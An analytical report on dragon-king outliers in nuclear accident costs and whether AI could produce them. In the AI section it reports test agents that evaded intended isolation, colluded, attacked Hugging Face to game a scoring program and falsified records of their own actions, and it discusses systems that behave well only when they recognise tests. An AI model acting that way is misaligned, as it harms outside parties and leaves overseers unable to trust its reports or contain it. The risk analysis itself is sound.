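The distribution of costs also seemed to change around 1980, soon after the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979. The 44 accidents before 1980 had a median cost of $283 million, and their tail fell off roughly exponentially. The 59 later ones had a median of $77 million but a much heavier tail, with α of about 0.55. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that reforms after Three Mile Island suppressed moderate accidents but not extreme ones. They also mention that the median may have fallen because operators began to report more small accidents.

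A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing accidents before and after 1980 gave p = 0.015, but the researchers had picked that date after seeing the change on a graph. The test also responds mainly to differences in the middle of a distribution, so it is better evidence for the lower median than for the heavier tail. If the law fitted to the later accidents had applied all along, there would still have been about a one-in-five chance that 44 accidents included none above $8.2 billion, the actual maximum before 1980. The absence of enormous accidents in the early decades could therefore be luck. Sornette and colleagues had found no significant change in the tail in their smaller dataset.

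### How soon to expect another Fukushima

The rate and the exponent together give a forecast. If N accidents a year cost more than $20 million, the yearly chance of one at least as costly as Fukushima, at $166 billion, is about

N · (20/166,000)^α.

With N = 1, the yearly chance of such an accident is 1.1% when α is 0.5 and 0.45% when α is 0.6. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2 by the yearly chance gives the time until an accident becomes more likely than not, which rises from 63 to 156 years when α increases by 0.1.

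The 2015 preprint of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* put the chance of another Fukushima within 50 years at 50%. This was the most pessimistic result from six combinations of rate and model. Across the six, the yearly chance ranges from 0.54% to 1.3%, so it would take about 53 to 128 years for the chance of such an accident to reach 50%. The revised version, published in a journal (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017), gave a range instead of the single 50-year estimate. A press release by Hakner (2016), *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*, shows that the revision also changed the cost figures.

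| | 2015 preprint | Published work |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents in the dataset | 174 | 216 |
| Cost of Fukushima | $166 billion | $166 billion |
| Cost of Chernobyl | $32 billion | $259 billion |
| Cost of Three Mile Island | $2.8 billion | $11 billion |
| Costliest accident | Fukushima, nearly 60% of the total | Chernobyl, about half of the total |
| 50% chance of another Fukushima | Within 50 years | Within 60–150 years |
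| 50% chance of another Three Mile Island | Within 10 years | Within 10–20 years |

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016), in *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, put the standard error of their forecasts at about 50%. The choice of model adds uncertainty. When they fitted one distribution to all the accidents in the preprint, without a break in 1980, α above $800 million was 0.87, which would lengthen the estimated wait for another Fukushima to about 310 years. They reject that model because they think the costs changed, but the evidence for the change is not strong.

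Average losses are even harder to estimate, because with α below 1 they depend on the cost of the worst possible accident, which can't be inferred from the record. The preprint's simplest model gives an average of about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, $5.4 billion if the limit is ten times higher, and $20 billion if it is a hundred times higher.

### Fukushima's share of the damage

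One of the 174 accidents in the preprint caused nearly 60% of the total damage. A heavy-tailed power law can produce a share that large without a dragon-king, so the share alone doesn't show that the accident was one.

Let M be the largest loss in a long record. Under a power law, the expected number of other losses larger than a fraction s of M is s^(−α) − 1. When α is below 1, these other losses add up to M · α/(1 − α) on average. The expected ratio of the total to the largest loss is therefore

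1 + α/(1 − α) = 1/(1 − α).

With α = 0.4, the ratio of the total loss to the largest loss is 1.67, which corresponds to a 60% share for the largest loss. With α = 0.55, the ratio is 2.2 and the share is 45%. Wheatley and Sornette note that Fukushima's share matches a pure power law with α = 0.4.

The actual share varies a lot from one record to another. For any fraction f of at least one half, the chance that the largest loss makes up more than f of the total is

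[sin(πα)/(πα)] · [(1 − f)/f]^α.

For f = 0.6, this gives 46% when α is 0.55 and 28% when α is 0.7, so an accident as dominant as Fukushima is unremarkable under either exponent. Fukushima's share also depends on how reliable the cost estimates are. It fell from nearly 60% to about a third when the cost of Chernobyl was revised.

### Tests for outliers

The outliers are more striking in the graph of radiation releases than in the graph of costs. Releases between 2 and 5 on the NAMS scale follow a power law, but four accidents, all between 7 and 8, lie far above the line: Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and the 1957 explosion at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union. The suspected dragon-kings by cost are Fukushima, Chernobyl and a 1995 accident at Tsuruga in Japan. Wheatley and Sornette applied several tests to the largest events in each list, using the older costs. The table gives the p-values.

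| Data | Events tested | Outward | Inward | Mixture | DK-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation | 15 | 0.015 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| Radiation | 20 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Cost | 18 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Cost | 20 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

Wheatley and Sornette used a 10% significance level, which for the outward test means a p-value below 0.03 for radiation or 0.04 for cost. For radiation, they rely on the mixture test because the four accidents form a tight cluster. For cost, where the suspected outliers are spread out, they find three outliers among 18 events and none among 20 with both sequential tests. They attribute the difference to a bend in the curve of smaller costs, and report that several tests reject the power law for every sample from 19 events down to 8. By their rule of thumb, such a long run of rejections is good evidence.

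The radiation result is weaker than its p-value of 0.01 suggests. Only 15 events were large enough to use, including the four suspected outliers. In Wheatley and Sornette's simulations of 15 events without outliers, the mixture test falsely detected outliers 16% of the time instead of the intended 10%. The preprint reports p = 0.04 for what appears to be the same test, with identical fitted values. More than 80% of the accidents have no radiation figure, and if researchers are more likely to estimate releases for famous accidents, missing data could explain part of the gap between 5 and 7.

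A gap in NAMS scores does not necessarily mean a gap in harm. Three Mile Island belongs to the cluster because its score of 7.9 is almost as high as Chernobyl's, yet Sornette and colleagues left it out of their count of large releases because little radioactive gas and iodine escaped. The NAMS formula uses the total amount of radioactivity and ignores the type of substance, although a gas that disperses quickly does far less harm than material that settles on farmland. Fukushima scored lower than Three Mile Island but cost 15 times as much, even on the revised figures.

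The preprint also treats the tails for radiation and cost as similar, because the fitted values are 0.72 and 0.61. But NAMS uses base-10 logarithms, while the cost value comes from natural logarithms. Converted to this report's α, the radiation exponent is about 0.3. The two estimates are then no longer close, though the errors are large enough that the true exponents could still be equal.

The revised costs make the two largest accidents look somewhat more unusual. In the preprint, one accident since 1980 had cost $166 billion or more. With 59 accidents and α at 0.55, a power law would produce at least one that large 34% of the time. The revised data include two, and the chance of at least two is about 6%. The change comes from a single new estimate for Chernobyl, and no single figure can capture the cost of an accident whose effects last for generations, so it is still unclear whether the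 largest costs are outliers from the power law.

### How an accident could run away

Wheatley and colleagues propose that an accident becomes uncontrollable above a threshold of about 5 on the NAMS scale, because failures then cause further failures faster than operators can contain them. This is physically plausible because reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown, so a long enough loss of cooling will damage the core and make every later repair harder. The cost of a release depends on what lies around the plant. Across 17 releases at Sellafield in England, the amount of radiation explained about half of the variation in the logarithm of cost.

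A cascade does not have to produce a dragon-king, however. Sornette and colleagues describe a simple model in which an accident breaks through one safety barrier after another. At each stage it continues with probability b, and each new stage does g times as much damage as the last. The chance of reaching stage n is bⁿ, and the damage there is proportional to gⁿ. If g is above 1, eliminating n gives a power law with

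α = ln(1/b) / ln g.

If half of accidents continue from each stage to the next and the damage grows by a factor g of 2.7 each time, α is 0.7, the value they found for costs. If g is below 1, the total damage cannot exceed a fixed limit. A small change in g can therefore move a plant from limited losses to losses that follow a power law, which is why they call the classification of safety regimes unstable.

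If b and g are constant, the largest accident is the one that got through the most barriers, like the avalanche that crosses the whole sandpile. A dragon-king requires b or g to rise once the accident is under way. Suppose b is 0.5 for the first five stages and 0.9 for the next five. An accident is about 19 times as likely to reach the tenth stage as it would be if b had stayed at 0.5. Wheatley and colleagues infer a threshold from the sizes of the releases, but they do not measure b on either side of it.

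Later work by Sornette's group uses more data on the early stages of accidents. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) cites an analysis of 1,250 safety-significant events. In *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks* (2022), Sornette and Ayoub combined a large database of incidents that could have led to severe accidents with their own general-purpose safety assessment models. They again report a power law with a separate dragon-king regime for the largest events. This is better than relying on a handful of disasters, but the severity assigned to an incident that stopped early depends on a model of what might have followed.

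They also attribute 95% of the risk to external factors. At Fukushima, for example, the tsunami both triggered the accident and was the shared cause of the failures. This emphasis on external factors is harder to square with Sornette's usual account of dragon-kings as events that a system produces largely by itself. The finding is encouraging for safety because new designs can target these factors. Sornette and Ayoub calculate that such designs could reduce accidents on the scale of Fukushima to about one in 300 years worldwide, compared with one in roughly 90 to 220 years in the published forecasts for existing reactors.

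### Learning from accidents

Some nuclear experts object that such statistics are meaningless because the industry fixes each weakness it discovers, and so is slightly different by the time of the next accident. After the Windscale fire of 1957, designers adopted the principle of multiple barriers against a radioactive release. After Three Mile Island, operators got full control-room simulators and new emergency instructions. Fukushima is leading to designs that can cool a reactor for long periods without mains electricity.

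Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers face the same problem with all their clients, who also learn from losses, yet still find stable patterns. They add that the costs of accidents in the 1980s and in 1990–2014 have almost the same distribution (p = 0.98). This is decent evidence against a large overall change, but there are too few of the rarest accidents to rule out a change in those.

The objection applies most strongly to forecasts. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) assumes that 388 reactors keep running and makes no allowance for improvements since Fukushima. Most of those reactors have older designs, so the results do not apply to a future fleet of new ones. The dataset has a similar problem with old accidents. Kyshtym and Rocky Flats, two of the costliest accidents in the preprint, happened at weapons plants in 1957. Neither is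 in Hakner's list of the 15 costliest accidents, whose earliest entry is from 1967, although their old cost estimates would have placed them there. Without Kyshtym, the cluster of radiation outliers shrinks to three.

### Blackouts and stolen data

Power blackouts have a thinner tail than nuclear accidents. *Not Normal*, a paper on errors in scientific measurement, gives α of about 1.5 to 2 for blackouts. The largest blackout should then be over ten times the second largest in only 1% to 3% of records, compared with 28% for nuclear costs with α = 0.55. A blackout that far above the rest would therefore be much stronger evidence of a dragon-king than a nuclear accident with the same lead.

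These exponents describe the tail as a whole and do not show whether the largest blackouts depart from it. The case for dragon-kings in power grids comes mainly from network models, which produce them under some rules but not others. If real failures sometimes spread through an entire connected grid, the best way to find them would be a mixture test on each grid's records separately.

For thefts of personal data, Sornette's exponent of 0.7 for the number of victims implies a tail nearly as heavy as that of nuclear costs. The largest theft should be at least ten times the second largest in 20% of datasets, so even an enormous one would not stand out. Estimating this exponent does not test for outliers either. A thief who gets into a database can often copy all of it, so the size of a theft may mostly reflect how many people's records the organisation held rather than any cascade. A case for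 dragon-kings here would need evidence that thefts grow beyond what database sizes predict, for instance because one stolen password gives access to many organisations at once.

### What the label requires

Researchers can call a technology's worst accidents dragon-kings only if they know how its minor ones develop. Wheatley and colleagues cite figures from France, where operators report about 12,000 events a year and classify 600 to 800 as significant for safety. Hardly any of these appear in the INES database. The researchers call for a rule like the European Union's Seveso directive, which emphasises the importance of near misses at hazardous industrial sites.

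Such records would allow a direct test of the proposed mechanism. For each near miss, investigators could note how many barriers failed and what kept the next one from failing. If the chance that the next barrier fails stays about the same throughout the sequence, an ordinary power law can explain even an accident far larger than all others. If that chance rises sharply after a certain barrier, the records would provide evidence of a runaway mechanism without relying on the size of the final disaster. Investigators would also need to record shared causes, because a flood that breaks four barriers at once can look like a runaway accident.

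Accident size has to be measured by the harm people care about. The record also has to be reasonably complete for moderate accidents, because otherwise a gap below the largest ones may only reflect missing reports. Analysts also need to know how much the technology was used and when its design changed, so that they do not mix accidents from different systems. New technologies will usually lack most of this information. In *Assessing Catastrophes—Dragon‐Kings, Black, and Gray Swans—for Science‐Policy*, Ricci and Sheng (2017) say that policy on catastrophes needs, among other things, pooled expert opinion about mechanisms and consequences. Experts can identify a plausible threshold before any accident has crossed it, but their estimate of how likely an accident is to continue past it would still need checking against near misses or experiments.

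## Whether AI could cause dragon-king events

Researchers have written little about AI and dragon-kings together. Sornette's 2026 paper on geopolitical crises applies the term to political and social upheavals, but not to AI accidents. The textbook with the appendix *Long-Tailed and Thin-Tailed Distributions* covers tail events and black swans as part of AI safety engineering, but has no section on dragon-kings. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) presents the closest formal model, but never uses the term "dragon-king".

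Anyone who thinks that AI could produce a dragon-king therefore has to combine Sornette's theory with AI research that had other aims. The argument needs four premises:

1. Many AI agents share a few underlying models and can influence one another, so coupling is strong and heterogeneity is low.
2. Past some threshold, an amplifying process starts.
3. The harm would exceed what ordinary incidents predict.
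4. Detectable precursors would come first.

A dragon-king does not strictly require coupled agents or precursors, but without precursors nobody could foresee it. The AI researchers discussed below do not draw conclusions about dragon-kings, so this section infers the links to Sornette's theory.

### Agents that influence one another

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps and can use software tools. A company can run thousands of copies at once, and copies of one model tend to react alike to the same situation. On Sornette's diagram of coupling and heterogeneity, they would have low heterogeneity, like blocks that all slip at nearly the same stress. But they are coupled only if one agent's actions change what others do.

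The best evidence on this comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research learned during six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, built on several models, to test their hacking skills, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Flaws in the test had made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how an automated program would score their work.

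METR's evidence clearly shows that some agents changed what others did, which is coupling in Sornette's sense. Similar behaviour alone would not show this, because 700 copies of a model facing the same impossible task might all cheat in the same way without any contact, just as one flood can disable three generators. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the exchange. One agent sent about a tenth of all task assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. (With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.) Some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

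The strength of the coupling is harder to judge. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% joined the exchange, so the event was not system-wide. The rest may never have found the channel, or may have had tasks they could complete. Many of the participating runs also ended at the same time early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, so nobody can tell how far the activity would otherwise have spread. METR also warns that its data missed a small fraction of the activity, and that it had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which are often unreliable, because there was so much data.

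The evidence for low heterogeneity is weaker. OpenAI's agents ran on several models, though they shared a test, a scoring program and much of their infrastructure. Agents in everyday use work for different owners on different tasks, which should make them less alike and give them fewer reasons to cooperate, but many of them can reach one another over the internet. The incident therefore shows that strong coupling between agents is a realistic possibility, but not that it is normal.

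It also cannot show that the attack was a dragon-king, because there is no distribution of other events to compare it with. Even a second event would hardly help. With two events, the DK-test gives p = 1/(1 + T), so T must reach 19 for p to fall to 5%. If the smaller event were twice the cutoff, the larger one would have to be 2^38 (about 275 billion) times as large as the smaller.

How to measure the attack's size is also undecided. It may be extraordinary in the number of agents involved but unremarkable in the damage done. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites the standard definition of an event as an occurrence or change in a set of circumstances, possibly with several causes and consequences. Under that definition, the attack could count as one event or hundreds. Investigators also chose to study it because it was striking, which would bias any comparison with incidents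 that nobody examined as closely.

### Perrier's threshold model

Perrier tries to show how crossing a threshold could lead to a heavy tail of losses. The model reduces an AI system to a single state x, such as how far its behaviour departs from what its makers intended. The state depends on a control parameter u, which could stand for computing power, autonomy or the intensity of attacks on the system's safeguards. Perrier calls this parameter α, but this report already uses α for the tail exponent.

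The model makes three assumptions:

- Below a critical value u_c, the system stays in a safe state with x near zero, and the loss Y is zero.
- Above u_c, the safe state disappears and the system jumps to a distant state. The loss then rises with x.
- The parameter u fluctuates at random and has some chance of exceeding u_c.

One useful result follows immediately. Since no loss occurs below the threshold,

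P(Y > y) ≤ P(u ≥ u_c)

for every positive y. Anyone who keeps u below the threshold prevents all large losses, whatever the shape of the tail.

To find that shape, suppose that above the threshold x is proportional to (u − u_c)^m and the loss is proportional to x^p. The loss is then proportional to (u − u_c)^(mp). It exceeds y when u passes the threshold by more than C·y^(1/(mp)), where C is a constant, so

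P(Y > y) = P(u > u_c + C·y^(1/(mp))).

For a fold, a common type of tipping point, m is 1/2.

Perrier draws two conflicting conclusions. The first is that for very large losses, the tail probability P(Y > y) becomes practically the same as the probability of crossing the threshold. This requires the distance past the threshold, C·y^(1/(mp)), to shrink to zero as y grows, but the formula makes it grow without limit. The second is that losses have a roughly Pareto tail, which requires P(Y > y) to fall towards zero. If the distance did shrink to zero, P(Y > y) would instead level off at the probability of crossing. The formula also has no jump, because the loss is zero at the threshold and rises continuously from there.

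Perrier also mentions a version in which x is proportional to (u − u_c)^(−m), so that the system moves furthest when u has only just crossed the threshold. That version does give a power law, as long as u has a positive probability density there. The possible tails are:

| Loss above the threshold | Distribution of u | Tail of the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Grows with distance past u_c | Exponential tail | Exponential if mp = 1, heavier if mp is above 1, thinner if below |
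| Grows with distance past u_c | Power-law tail with exponent k | Power law with α = k/(mp) |
| Greatest just past u_c | Positive density at u_c | Power law with α = 1/(mp) |

When the loss grows with distance past the threshold, it follows a power law only if the fluctuations of u already do. In the version where the threshold itself creates the power law, barely crossing it does more harm than going far beyond it, which seems an odd assumption for most AI risks.

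Neither version of the model produces dragon-kings. Losses are zero below the threshold, so the jumps make up the whole tail and there are no ordinary incidents for them to stand out from. It would become a dragon-king model if it had small losses below the threshold and a large minimum loss for every crossing. If crossings were rare, the result would resemble the earlier example with two populations of events. Perrier's model includes neither change, and Perrier says that what the parameter u represents is still debated.

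### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research itself is the most concrete candidate for an amplifying process, because better AI makes researchers more productive, and they then build better AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) objects that positive feedback does not imply runaway growth. Shortages of computing power or data, slow experiments, human decisions and diminishing returns can all limit growth.

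*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong the feedback must be for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given capability. From past data, it estimates that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, and that efficiency has grown about as fast as research effort. Progress then accelerates by itself if doubling efficiency more than doubles research effort, which requires each point on the index to raise research productivity by about 15%.

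Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI had made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by just under half. The engineers' estimate is probably too high, which would make the feedback weaker still. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing. They conclude that the feedback does not yet sustain itself but could in the near future.

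More recent evidence points to faster progress. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports on an 11-week assessment by METR from November 2026. METR found that Anthropic's benchmark results had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. It found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the coming year, but said AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's report shortly before selling shares to the public, and redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Outsiders therefore cannot check the 80% figure, which METR calls very uncertain.

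Even if the figures are right, faster progress does not establish that the threshold has been crossed. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains the difference with a quantity similar to the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R = χa/σ.

Here a is how strongly a gain in AI capability raises later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that effect that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if R is below 1, the effect fades. In the basic model, more money or computing power speeds up progress without changing R, so progress can be rapid when R is below 1 and slow when R is just above 1.

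Burtsev also shows that several laboratories can cross the threshold together when none would alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has an R of 0.7 from its own research, and improvements at either one add 0.4 to the other. The combined R is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, which exceeds the threshold of 1. Coupling can therefore matter in AI research as well as among agents. But the amplification may not last, because R falls as progress gets harder. In Burtsev's scenario with the strongest feedback, the time between broadly competent AI and far more capable AI shrinks from 72 years to less than half a year, after which R drops back below 1. He chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism, not to forecast.

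Existing systems still depend heavily on people. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that edited some of its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Its best edit raised its score on a set of maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. However, each session started again from the original model, so the gains did not build on one another, as a runaway process would require.

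A feedback loop in research is therefore real and probably strengthening, but nobody has shown that it has crossed a threshold. Even if it does, faster research would lead to a dragon-king only if the new capabilities also caused harm before anyone could contain it. Cunningham and colleagues warn that sudden gains would leave less time to put safeguards in place.

### Whether ordinary incidents would mislead

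The Hugging Face attack is one reason to expect harm beyond what ordinary incidents predict. If most incidents involve a single agent, the record mainly reflects what one agent can do, while hundreds of agents working together can do things that none could do alone. Copies of an agent can also spread much faster than human accomplices. But defenders repair weaknesses, operators shut systems down, and large attacks attract attention, which could make the largest incidents rarer than a power law predicts.

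A record of past incidents can't settle the question. Suppose developers have recorded 1,000 AI incidents and none of them ran away. If each had the same independent chance p of doing so, the chance of such a clean record was (1 − p)^1,000. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.003.

The record therefore puts the 95% upper bound on the probability of a runaway at about 0.3% per incident, which still allows for three runaways in the next 1,000 incidents. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million incidents without a runaway.

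Even this bound holds only if the systems stay the same and the incidents are independent. If a new generation of models accounts for just 100 of the incidents, the bound for that generation is about 3%, and a newly released model has no record yet. If one flaw makes 1,000 copies of a model fail in the same week, those failures are closer to one observation than to 1,000.

A sceptic could accept all this and still question whether the dragon-king concept is needed, since an ordinary heavy tail is dangerous enough. Suppose the costs of AI incidents above $1 million follow a power law with α = 0.7, the value that Sornette and his colleagues found for nuclear accidents. Each incident would then have about a 0.006% chance of costing at least $1 trillion, and the chance of at least one such disaster in 1,000 incidents would be about 6%. That chance falls to 0.1% if α = 1 and rises to 63% if α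 = 0.5. These exponents are only illustrations. Perrier notes that data on AI risk are scarce, and uncertainty about α alone could change the estimate as much as a separate dragon-king mechanism would.

This objection seems right for someone deciding whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all, since a 6% chance of a trillion-dollar loss is reason enough to act. But the distinction matters for deciding what to do. Under a single power law, halving the number of incidents also halves the expected number of catastrophes. If catastrophes have their own mechanism, a company could fix nearly all its minor faults and hardly reduce the risk of catastrophe. Similarly, reinforcing nodes in one network model stopped most failures but not the largest.

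### Harm that accumulates

An AI catastrophe may also result from many smaller harms rather than a single huge event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or irreversible decline. In the decisive scenario, an extremely capable system causes an abrupt catastrophe. In the accumulative scenario, smaller harms such as manipulation, disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses gradually weaken institutions, markets and public trust.

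Ranking incidents by size is badly suited to the accumulative scenario. A thousand disruptions that each do 1 unit of damage are as harmful as one disaster that does 1,000, but no outlier test would flag any of the small disruptions. The total damage could even exceed the sum of the individual harms if each disruption makes society less able to cope with the next.

However, Kasirzadeh's account of accumulation is compatible with dragon-kings. Once society has become fragile enough, a modest disturbance triggers failures that spread between connected systems and reinforce one another, ending in irreversible collapse. This resembles the models in which load builds up quietly until one cascade releases it. The collapse could be a dragon-king in society rather than in an AI system. A database of AI incidents might not include it, because the trigger could be a bank failure or a drought.

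The clearer alternative to a dragon-king is harm that builds up with no final trigger, such as a slow and permanent loss of trust. In that case, researchers would do better to track the total of small harms than to look for outliers. If there is a final trigger, they would also need to measure how much resilience is left. Kasirzadeh suggests using past trends, expert judgement and continuous monitoring to set critical thresholds, but does not estimate any.

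### Whether there would be a warning

According to Sornette and Osorio, temporary structures can make extreme events predictable. These structures should be easier to observe in AI systems than in the Earth's crust, because developers can record almost everything their systems do. The record of the Hugging Face attack contains such a structure. The agents' main message exchange began on the evening of 8 July, large joint projects formed over the next two days, and the attack began on 11 July. Someone reading the messages as they appeared would have had more than two days to act.

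This argument relies on hindsight. Nobody has published a count of similar exchanges that came to nothing, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. The signal also consisted of messages in a channel that OpenAI had not intended to exist, so a monitor would have had to know to look there.

A more serious problem is that AI systems, unlike geological faults, can interfere with the evidence used to monitor them. METR found that agents in the July incident had looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and that about 7% of the records it examined contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale. The agents had expected the scoring program to check how they completed their tasks, so they tried to make cheating look legitimate. A warning system that relied on such records could miss the behaviour it was meant to detect.

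Systems that behave differently when tested create a similar problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous, and a test catches a dangerous system 90% of the time. A clean result lowers the chance of danger to about 1%. But if a dangerous system recognises the test 80% of the time and behaves well when it does, the test catches it only 18% of the time, and a clean result lowers the chance only to just over 8%. Repeating the test would add little if the system recognised it each time.

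The threshold in AI research might also pass unnoticed. In Burtsev's model, a small lead in capability grows at a rate of about

vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

when R is near 1. Here vσ is the rate at which the lead would fade without feedback, and τ is the time before an improvement makes later research more productive. If vσ is 1 per year, τ is half a year and R has just reached 1.05, the lead grows by only about 3% a year, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. Burtsev therefore recommends measuring the feedback itself instead of waiting for benchmark results to take off.

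The data for this are mostly missing. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people and computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how far AI companies have automated their research. Assurances from the companies are not a substitute for these data. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, but an external review by METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this. METR's conclusion does not show that the risk is high.

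Finally, researchers have no earlier examples from which to learn the precursors of a first catastrophe, as they did with the electronic circuits and pressure tanks. As a partial substitute, they could let groups of agents interact in a sealed environment and study what happens before cooperation spreads. But they would still have to show that the same signs appear outside it, where the agents have different tools and opportunities. Some AI catastrophes may well have precursors, but depending on recognising them the first time would be unwise.

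### What each view recommends

A decision-maker who does not know whether AI can produce dragon-kings has four broad options. The table compares how useful each would be if AI can produce them and if it cannot.

| Approach | What it needs | If all incidents share one heavy tail | If catastrophes have their own mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from incidents | A long record from unchanged systems | Gives a rough estimate of frequency | Can be far too low |
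| Scenario-based estimates | Imagined events with judged probabilities and losses | Help with sizes not yet seen | Can include the mechanism before it acts |
| Monitoring for thresholds | A known threshold and reliable measurements | May give little warning | May allow people to intervene in time |
| Limits on coupling | Barriers that hold | Reduce events that grow by spreading | Can contain a cascade that nobody foresaw |

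Extrapolation takes little effort, and it would work better with fuller incident records. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish which models were involved in an incident, which safeguards were active, whether separate copies colluded and whether the behaviour can be traced to particular training runs. Analysts need more than a count of incidents to separate one-off faults from incidents that spread between agents, and these details would help.

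In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) start with events that do not appear in any record. They warn of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They propose that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the groups would repeat the process regularly. Insurers in the United States already do something similar for terrorism. In a 2024 exercise, a federal programme asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary bomb that spread radioactive material over part of Atlanta.

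Including such scenarios can greatly change an estimate of expected losses. Suppose recorded AI incidents cost $100 million a year, and underwriters give an unprecedented $1 trillion disaster a 1 in 1,000 chance each year. The scenario adds $1 billion to the expected annual loss, ten times the recorded amount. At 1 in 10,000 it would add only $100 million, and at 1 in 100 it would add $10 billion. The method includes the missing event in the estimate, but the result depends heavily on a probability that nobody can check against experience.

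Carpenter and colleagues show with a mathematical model that, under reasonable assumptions about costs, repeating this process gives better estimates than relying on observed events alone. They also expect it to restrain excessive pessimism, because writing out an implausible scenario in detail exposes its weak steps. That may be true, but a vivid story can also make an unlikely event seem more probable, which is one reason to keep the writers separate from the underwriters. The process also cannot cover events that nobody imagines. For dragon-kings, the most useful scenarios would describe how a small incident could grow step by step, so that researchers could test each step.

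Monitoring is most useful once such a step is known. Perrier's result that no large loss occurs below the threshold would justify a safety margin around it, but only after someone has identified the right parameter. For research feedback, the 15% figure from Cunningham and colleagues is a provisional threshold, but it comes from a rough model, and the company with the relevant data may have commercial reasons not to share it.

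People can limit coupling without predicting when a catastrophe will come or knowing whether it would be a dragon-king. If an operator divides 10,000 agents into isolated groups of 100, a failure that spreads by communication can reach at most 1% of them while the barriers hold. The operator could also limit how many agents share a tool, and stop all the agents when a few make unauthorised contact. In the earlier example of two laboratories, halving the transfer between them from 0.4 to 0.2 would reduce the combined R from 1.1 to 0.9. But it would also slow the spread of safety research, which laboratories share through many of the same channels as other advances.

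The Hugging Face attack also shows how such limits can fail. OpenAI had a sound plan to isolate its agents, but the barrier did not hold. Using different models may not be enough either, since agents built on different models can still cooperate if they can communicate and share a goal. Operators would therefore have to test the barriers, preferably by giving agents a strong incentive to get around them in an environment where doing so causes no harm.
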